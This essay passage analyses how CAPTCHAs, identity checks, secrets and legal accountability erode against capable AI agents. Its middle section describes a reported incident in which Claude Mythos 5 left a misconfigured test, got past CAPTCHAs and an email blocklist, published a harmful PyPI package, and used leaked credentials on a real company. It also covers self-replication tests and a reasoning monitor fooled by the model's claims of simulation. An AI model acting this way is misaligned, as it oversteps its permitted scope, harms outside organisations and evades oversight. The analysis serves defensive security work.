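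The five models tested could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass KYC checks. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest version of each family's task was counted.

According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests are simplified, and an average across tasks can be misleading when a model has to complete every stage. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of three stages and 5% of the time at a KYC check. Its average is 69%, but it gets through all four stages less than 4% of the time. Progress on the KYC tasks alone would therefore be more informative than the average.

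A model that fails one company's KYC check can look for a company that doesn't run one. Failing a check would reliably prevent copying only if every seller of computing power ran one of similar strength and the model couldn't steal the computing power instead.

### How Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package

The most detailed public record of an agent working through a layered gate comes from an accident, one of four incidents in which Claude models got from a misconfigured test into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to be attacking a fictional company. It decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software, because it expected a machine in the exercise to install the package.

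Publishing required an account, and Anthropic's July report describes the chain of obstacles that followed. The account needed an email address, the email address needed a phone number, and the phone number cost money. Anthropic's longer assessment, from September, divides the run into 1,881 numbered actions and marks the main periods:

| Actions | What the model was doing | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
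| 30 | Reaches the internet | – |
| 60–69 | Decides to publish the package | under 1% |
| 85–300 | Tries many email providers | 11% |
| 300–560 | Looks for a phone number and briefly for money | 14% |
| 560–1395 | No label on the timeline | 44% |
| 1395–1450 | Publishes the package, which real machines install | 3% |
| 1456–1560 | Collects credentials and uses them on a real company | 6% |
| 1685–1881 | Tries a second harmful package | 10% |

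The assessment describes most of the session only as attempts to upload the package, which included trying to register email accounts and find phone numbers. Anthropic also published the transcript, and the data scientist Colin Fraser read through it. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) reports his conclusion that the model spent most of the session on CAPTCHAs, "like 95% of the transcript" by his estimate.

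That figure is a loose estimate. It is almost certainly wrong as a share of actions, since about 30% of them came before the search for an email address or after publication began. It may be more accurate as a share of the text, because the model wrote at length about each puzzle. The timeline and Fraser's reading suggest that CAPTCHAs took up much of the unlabelled stretch, but they don't establish how much.

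The puzzles seem to have guarded more than one step. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) places the CAPTCHA at PyPI's own registration. Fraser's posts also connect the puzzles with getting an email address. They describe the model solving CAPTCHAs needlessly for half an hour before it detected that it had already created an address. At another point it failed to detect that a puzzle had opened in a new window.

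At least some of the puzzles came from hCaptcha, which defends puzzles as a way to slow attackers down. They clearly slowed the model, but that was not enough to stop it, because it had no customer waiting and no budget that ran out before it succeeded. Anthropic says the runs in these incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an attacker that can keep trying for that long needs to succeed only once.

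### Which obstacles held

| Obstacle | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Capability gap | Probably cost the most effort, but didn't prevent registration |
| Email address | Secret-based, plus a list of blocked providers | The model found a provider that PyPI hadn't blocked |
| Phone number | Secret-based | Held, but another route avoided it |
| Payment for a phone number | Price, protected by secrets | Held, but another route avoided it |
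| Legal responsibility for the package | Accountability | No such check appears in Anthropic's account |
| Login to a security company's database | Secret-based | Failed because the company's own scanner leaked the credentials |

The phone number and payment requirements stopped the model for different reasons than the puzzles did. A texted code tests whether the visitor controls the number, not how skilled they are. The model looked for a free number, then tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency, but all of these attempts failed. If every way to get an account had required a phone number or payment, the run might well have ended there.

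The phone requirement was stronger than the blocklist, but it made no difference to the result because a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked offered another route. A blocklist closes routes one at a time, so a single overlooked provider can defeat it.

Secrets are less useful at registration than at login. A website can ask an existing customer to prove they hold a key it has on record, but it shares no secret with a newcomer, so it has to rely on a puzzle, proof of identity, or something another company has issued, such as a phone number. An agent that can't break into any existing account may therefore still be able to open a new one.

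The security company's live database, the most valuable target in the incident, took the model much less work to reach than the account did. The model needed more than 1,300 actions to get from its decision to a published package, then about 100 to collect leaked credentials and use them in the database. The company was one of 15 organisations whose machines installed the package. Anthropic believes all 15 were security vendors inspecting new packages, so the damage could have been far worse if ordinary users had installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour.

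An identity check might have stopped the model because it would have been a sign that the internet was real, as well as a demand for a person. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from action 81 and asked why it was proceeding if the target might be real. The model's answer included a promise to abort if it met "genuine-looking identity verification". That promise is weak evidence, because the model's answers about its situation contradicted one another, and it had already dismissed PyPI's bot protection as part of a simulation.

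All these action counts come from one run by one model. Another attempt might have found the unblocked email provider after ten tries, or never. Anthropic repeated parts of the scenario to measure how often models would take harmful actions, not how long each obstacle would delay them. In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Schneier mentions unofficial reports of GPT-6 Astra clearing every level of a CAPTCHA game, but one success doesn't establish a success rate either.

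### Prices and rate limits

The payment that blocked Claude Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of barrier. A person can have the skill, know the account number and be willing to accept responsibility, and still be unable to pay because the account is empty. A price stops people and machines alike if they lack the money or don't think the action is worth it.

A price often depends on the other barriers to keep software out. Software that has no money of its own needs access to someone else's, which a password or key protects. A card payment also leaves a name that investigators can trace. But a $5 fee doesn't stop an agent whose owner gives it $50 a month. Better models could make fees less effective by earning money or by making the action behind the fee more profitable.

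Like a price, a rate limit, which caps how often someone may act, is most useful against volume. If a registry let each account publish one new package a day, publishing 1,000 a day would take 1,000 accounts. A cleverer program would need just as many, because the cap doesn't depend on how quickly it works. But like curl's limit on pull requests, the cap fails if accounts are easy to get, and at 2 cents each, 1,000 accounts would cost only $20.

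A rate limit wouldn't have prevented the PyPI incident, because one package was enough, but a delay might have. If nobody could install a new package for its first day, PyPI's security systems would have had time to remove this one before the 15 machines ran it, provided they could detect it without those installations. Honest programmers would also have to wait, which matters when a package contains an urgent fix.

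### Computational work

Some websites require a visitor's browser to do some computation. Cloudflare's Turnstile, an alternative to picture puzzles, uses this method, called proof-of-work, according to United Nations University. In a simple version, the website sends a random number and the browser looks for a second number. When a standard scrambling function combines the two, the result must begin with, say, 20 zeros in binary. Only about one candidate in a million (2^20) works, so the browser usually has to try many, but the website can check the answer with a single calculation.

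The search works as a small price for each pass. It resembles guessing a key, but nobody holds the answer in advance, and anyone can find it by doing the work. A computer does that work for every visitor, human or not, so the search isn't a capability-gap barrier. If each search takes one second of processor time and an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, a million passes cost about $14, compared with $10,000 for puzzles at 1 cent each.

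If the website makes the search 100 times harder, the attacker's bill rises to about $1,400. But an honest visitor with a similar processor would wait 100 seconds, and someone with an old phone would wait longer. As with a picture puzzle, the website can't make proof-of-work harder than its slowest honest visitors will tolerate. Faster chips also erode proof-of-work, although better language models don't.

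### Being there in person

Physical presence counts as a wide capability gap, but it also limits scale and adds accountability. A person can be in only one place at a time, so opening 10,000 accounts at a bank counter takes 10,000 visits. The visitor also risks being recognised or arrested, even if their documents are false.

An agent with money could still hire a different person to attend each visit on its behalf. The clerk could confirm that a human took part each time, but not who chose the action. Paying a few dollars per visit would be expensive for a spammer but trivial for a thief who expected to steal thousands.

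### No connection, and checks on the action itself

Isolation should have contained Claude Mythos 5. No skill, password or willing owner can get a message out of a computer with no connection to anything, leaving no routes in the cost formula. Isolation is very strong while it lasts, but one configuration mistake can remove it completely. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

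Other barriers examine what someone is trying to do instead of who they are. PyPI's removal of the package is an example. A scanner that recognises harmful code stops a human author as readily as a program, so it doesn't depend on machines being worse than people at some task. But it must be able to detect harmful code even when the author tries to disguise it, so more skilled software can either erode this barrier or improve it.

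Anthropic tested this kind of barrier by running several automated monitors on the incidents afterwards. Filters from a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic had studied in depth, and Claude Code's automated checker would have blocked two. A new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught all but the PyPI incident, which it missed because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. A monitor that judged only the upload would not have been misled by those statements.

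A model's training or instructions may also lead it to stop. When the researchers edited the transcript to make explicit that a machine was live on the public internet, Claude Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action. Three turns later, the rate was 40%. Only the developer or user can provide this barrier, so a registry that receives packages from strangers can't rely on it.

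## How fast each kind erodes

Capability gaps erode as new models appear and prices fall, secrets erode through leaks and mathematical discoveries, and legal responsibility erodes as law or habit changes. If the central claim is right, capability gaps erode fastest.

This claim is about how fast each barrier erodes, not which is strongest today. For example, a puzzle that costs a cent to pass is still a better defence than a password a thief already has.

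### How quickly skill gets cheaper

Let *c*₀ be what software has to spend to pass a check today, and assume that this cost halves every *h* months. After *t* months it is

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Someone who gains *v* from each pass stays away until the cost falls below *v*, which takes

*t** = *h* × log₂(*c*₀/*v*) months.

If *h* is four months, a check that costs $5 to pass works for about 27 months against someone who would gain 5 cents by passing it. Raising the cost to $50 adds only another 13 months, and each further 13 months requires another tenfold increase.

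Published prices suggest that *h* is a few months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, which means it halved every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. At the slowest of these rates, the price halves every 3.8 months, and at the fastest, every five weeks. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls will last, and its data end in March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

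*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* measures how fast the cost of running AI models on difficult programming tasks falls. In its main example, matching GPT-4's score on one test cost about 60 cents with GPT-4 itself and 0.14 cents with a later open model.

None of these figures is the price of passing a CAPTCHA or completing a form on a real website. Some of an attacker's expenses, such as phone numbers, don't fall when models improve. The formula also applies only once some model can do the task, and until then the attacker has to pay a person. Paying a person to solve an ordinary picture puzzle never cost more than a few cents, so cheaper models make the biggest difference to long forms and letters, which used to take expensive human time.

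It is harder to predict when a model will first manage a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided doubles about every eight months. It also puts open models, which anyone can download, four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company can train its model to refuse to solve CAPTCHAs, but this may delay attackers only until an open model catches up.

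### How long secrets last

If a secret has the same chance *q* of being exposed or broken every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

At 1% a year, 97% of secrets survive three years. At 10% a year, 73% do.

Two very different risks can have the same *q*. If each of a service's million customers has a 1% chance per year of leaking a key, about 10,000 keys leak every year, and the service can employ people to deal with them. If there is instead a 1% chance per year that someone breaks the algorithm behind all the keys, nothing happens in most years, but a break makes all million keys fail together. The average yearly loss is the same, but only the leaks are predictable enough to plan for.

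The time it takes to replace a broken secret matters as well. If replacement takes *r* years and starts when the break happens, the secret is broken for a long-run share of the time equal to

*qr* / (1 + *qr*).

An algorithm with a 2% chance of failing each year lasts 50 years on average. If replacing it takes ten years, its users rely on a broken algorithm a sixth of the time, compared with about 2% of the time if replacing it takes one year. This supports the NSA's advice, as Otto summarises it, that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength.

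Past replacements were slow, including several of hash functions, which condense a document into a short fingerprint for signing. Researchers used a flaw in the MD5 hash function to forge a website certificate in 2008, and browser makers took until 2013 to drop MD5 completely, according to Cloudflare. This was a fairly easy case because browsers already supported MD5's successor, SHA-1. According to The Register's *Microsoft plans St Valentine's Day massacre for SHA‑1* (2016), browser makers announced the end of SHA-1 certificates 12 years after researchers first found flaws in SHA-1.

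*An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) says the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took about ten years from the first official notice to wide adoption, even though the two functions do the same job. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) says the move from the DES cipher to AES took 16 years, and argues that the post-quantum transition cannot take less than ten years.

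In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would replace the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now (Anthropic, 2026). The statement says the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, so a replacement already exists. But software companies can update their own systems far more easily than a government can replace equipment it bought to last 20 years.

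The US government has a discouraging record of adopting new cryptography on time. Federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's address records, but nearly 17 years later some federal domains are still unsigned (Hurst, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026). Even so, deadlines for the post-quantum transition are getting earlier. An executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto, although EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives 2031 for signatures. NIST published its general timetable on 27 October and promised a more aggressive one just over five weeks later (Soghoian, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

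Replacement is expensive but affordable for most organisations. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* cites an estimate by the consulting firm BCG that an organisation spending $1 billion a year on computing could complete the transition for about $25 million if it started at once. Waiting until 2035 might double the cost. Carmakers would each pay $400 million to $750 million, because they have to update computers inside vehicles.

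### What changes a legal duty

The simplest model of a legal duty is a constant. An engineer who must sign balcony drawings today will still have to sign them next year, however good the software gets, unless the rule changes. A rule change takes effect on a particular date and can make the duty stricter or looser.

The time between a law's proposal and its taking effect can vary by years. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, took about a year. The European Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive in September 2022, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, more than four years later. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability the same day, but withdrew it in 2025 before it became law.

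Courts and companies can act faster. New York's courts imposed the lawyers' affirmation in foreclosure cases with a single order, and Wells Fargo made customers responsible for their agents' instructions by changing a contract. Legal responsibility can therefore change quickly, but only if somebody decides to change it, whereas a puzzle gets weaker even if its owner does nothing.

Habits can change without any such decision. AISI reports that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets, and no legislature had to approve that. The duty and the attention people give it should therefore be measured separately. A useful measure of attention is the share of items that a reviewer has time to read properly. If the number of items doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, that share can fall by half while the law stays the same.

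### One service over three years

A hypothetical company issues safety certificates online. Customers complete a long technical application, log in with a key and wait for an inspector to sign the certificate. The inspector is legally responsible for every signature. The numbers below are invented, but the four-month halving time is close to the slower published estimates.

- Completing the application costs software $16 at the start, and the cost halves every four months.
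- Each customer has a 3% chance per year of leaking the key, and there is a 1% chance per year that somebody breaks the algorithm.
- The inspector can review 48 applications a day. The company receives 40 a day at first, and the number doubles every year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for software to complete an application | $16 | $2 | 25 cents | 3 cents |
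| Chance that a customer's original key is still safe | 100% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Is the inspector liable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of applications the inspector can review | 100% | 60% | 30% | 15% |

After 16 months, the form no longer deters speculative applications that are worth $1 to the sender. After three years, the key is probably still safe and the inspector's legal position is unchanged, but the inspector has time to read only about one application in seven. The weakened form could account for much of this extra work, because people send more applications when each one costs less.

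The company can respond to each problem. Redesigning the form after a year so that completing it with software costs eight times as much would restore the original $16 cost and gain 12 months, but honest customers might also need longer to complete it. Replacing leaked keys would be cheap. Of 10,000 customers, about 870 would have leaked their keys after three years, but if the company cancelled each leaked key within a week, only about six stolen keys would work at any one time. Restoring full review would require seven inspectors by the third year, or a limit of 48 certificates a day.

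### The kinds compared

Secrets and accountability each need two rows in the comparison, because in each case one part can fail while the other holds.

| Barrier | What erodes it | Smoothly or in jumps? | Can the defender restore it? | Is failure visible? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Better and cheaper models | Mostly smoothly, after a jump when a model first manages the task | Yes, with a new task that people can still do | Partly, because good imitations look like people | AI companies set the pace, and the website chooses the task |
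| Secret, against mathematics | A new attack | In jumps | Yes, with a new algorithm, in months or in more than a decade | Only if someone publishes the attack or catches it in use | Researchers, then standards bodies and operators |
| Secret, against leaks | Theft, carelessness and lending | Steadily across many users, suddenly for each one | Yes, cheaply, by cancelling the key | Often not before somebody misuses it | The holder and the service |
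| Legal duty | New laws, rulings and contracts | In jumps | Yes, with another law, ruling or contract | Usually, because most rules are public | Legislatures, courts and companies |
| Review behind a signature | Workload and habit | Gradually, but sometimes within hours | Yes, with more reviewers or fewer items | Rarely, without a test or an accident | The employer |

A failure does more damage when it is hidden, because defenders can't repair a barrier they don't know has failed. The undisclosed weaknesses that the NSA warned of in December are an extreme case. NIST (2026) published its own short statement on 3 December, and Soghoian points out that it names no algorithms either.

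Outsiders have to guess from the wording. Hurst is cautious about reading the NSA's advice as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken, because its earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and longer RSA keys. According to Soghoian, Schneier has since heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken, but cryptographers may call an algorithm broken even when no attack on it is practical. A website owner can't tell from this whether a login with a P-256 key is safe, or for how long.

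### Puzzles have outlived many predictions

Critics have predicted the end of the CAPTCHA for years, but websites still use it. Defenders can also recover after a puzzle is defeated, as Wang and colleagues showed by redesigning one. Better instructions, worked examples and retries didn't eliminate the models' failures on hard puzzles, so they attribute those failures to structural weaknesses in how models locate points and keep count. If they are right, a well-designed puzzle could last longer than we would expect from the price data.

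In the cost model, a redesign raises *c*₀. If each new puzzle is eight times as expensive for software to solve as the old one is by then, and *h* is four months, the website needs a new puzzle every year. It can keep replacing puzzles for as long as designers find tasks that people still do easily. Wang and colleagues tested only models from 2025, so their results can't show how long the supply of such tasks will last.

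This objection limits the claim but doesn't overturn it. The practice of using puzzles can last much longer than any particular puzzle, which erodes quickly. A barrier that someone has to reinvent every year erodes faster than a key that works for ten years. Continued use is also weak evidence that puzzles stop capable software, since a website may keep one just to make bulk abuse slightly more expensive.

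### A leak can come first

A secret can easily be the weakest part of a service today, for example if an employee has published a working key. A claim about how fast secrets erode can still hold in that case, but leaks can also be fast enough to change the order of the three kinds.

The certificate company's form stops deterring speculative applications after 16 months. For a customer's key to have an even chance of failing by then, *q* would have to be about 41% a year. The rate is probably far lower for keys that never leave a hardware token, judging by Google's study of account theft. But the hypothetical customer who used one password on 50 websites had a 39% chance of exposure each year, so that password would fail about as fast as the form.

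The objection therefore overturns the ordering for carelessly kept secrets, but not for random keys that stay in protected hardware and that their owners can cancel quickly. Many businesses have both kinds, and an attacker will look for the carelessly kept ones. A security team that assumes secrets erode slowly because its algorithms are strong could therefore spend money on longer keys when it needs to find and cancel the keys already in circulation.

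### A signature can stop meaning anything

The most damaging objection is that human review can erode quickly. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the refusal rate for a dangerous command fell by more than two-thirds within a session. This was faster than any published fall in the price of AI, although the testers weren't liable for the damage. But mortgage signers who were personally answerable for their sworn statements also stopped reading what they signed, under a workload their employers set.

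Whether this overturns the ordering depends on what accountability is meant to do. It can guarantee compensation for as long as the law and the signer's money last. But its ability to stop a faulty action beforehand can disappear within months, or within an afternoon. Accountability is therefore among the fastest-eroding barriers when the goal is prevention, which is usually what matters for a payment that nobody can reverse.

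A person who signs without reading can still slow software down a little, because the software has to wait for the signature. That delay can also disappear if the company lets a program sign on the person's behalf. A court might still hold the person liable, even though no human was involved in the decision.

### Better models affect all three

The same improvement in AI can affect all three barriers, although the three models give each an independent rate of erosion. An AI model that solves puzzles more cheaply may also search for leaked keys and flaws in ciphers, and produce false identity documents. Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also acknowledge in their statement that laboratories in other countries can make similar progress.

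This makes a constant *q* too optimistic. In an invented example, an algorithm has a 1% chance of failing in the first year. If that chance stays at 1%, the algorithm has a 94% chance of surviving six years. If it doubles every year, the chance of survival falls to 49%. Nobody has enough data to estimate the real trend. The yearly chance of failure could also fall as strong models expose the weak algorithms and people stop using them.

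Relying on several checks at once also protects a service less when the checks can fail for the same reason. One new model may defeat all of them, just as one image tool can fake both photographs in an identity check.

A mathematical discovery could weaken legal responsibility without any change in the law. Courts often need a digital signature to show who approved an action. Hurst warns that a practical attack on the elliptic curves used today would let someone impersonate a server or sign a software update. The same attack could let someone forge an engineer's approval of drawings, or let an engineer who did approve them claim the signature was forged. Engineers would still have a duty to answer for the drawings, but it would be harder to prove who had breached it.

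Because the barriers depend on one another, the order in which they erode holds only within limits. Over many years, a secret should outlast a puzzle, because its owner can move to a new algorithm without making the task harder for people. In the year after a major discovery, though, secrets may fail faster than puzzles and stay broken until their owners finish moving to a new algorithm. Legal responsibility should survive such a year best where the evidence doesn't depend on one kind of signature, such as when an engineer approves drawings in a recorded meeting as well as online.
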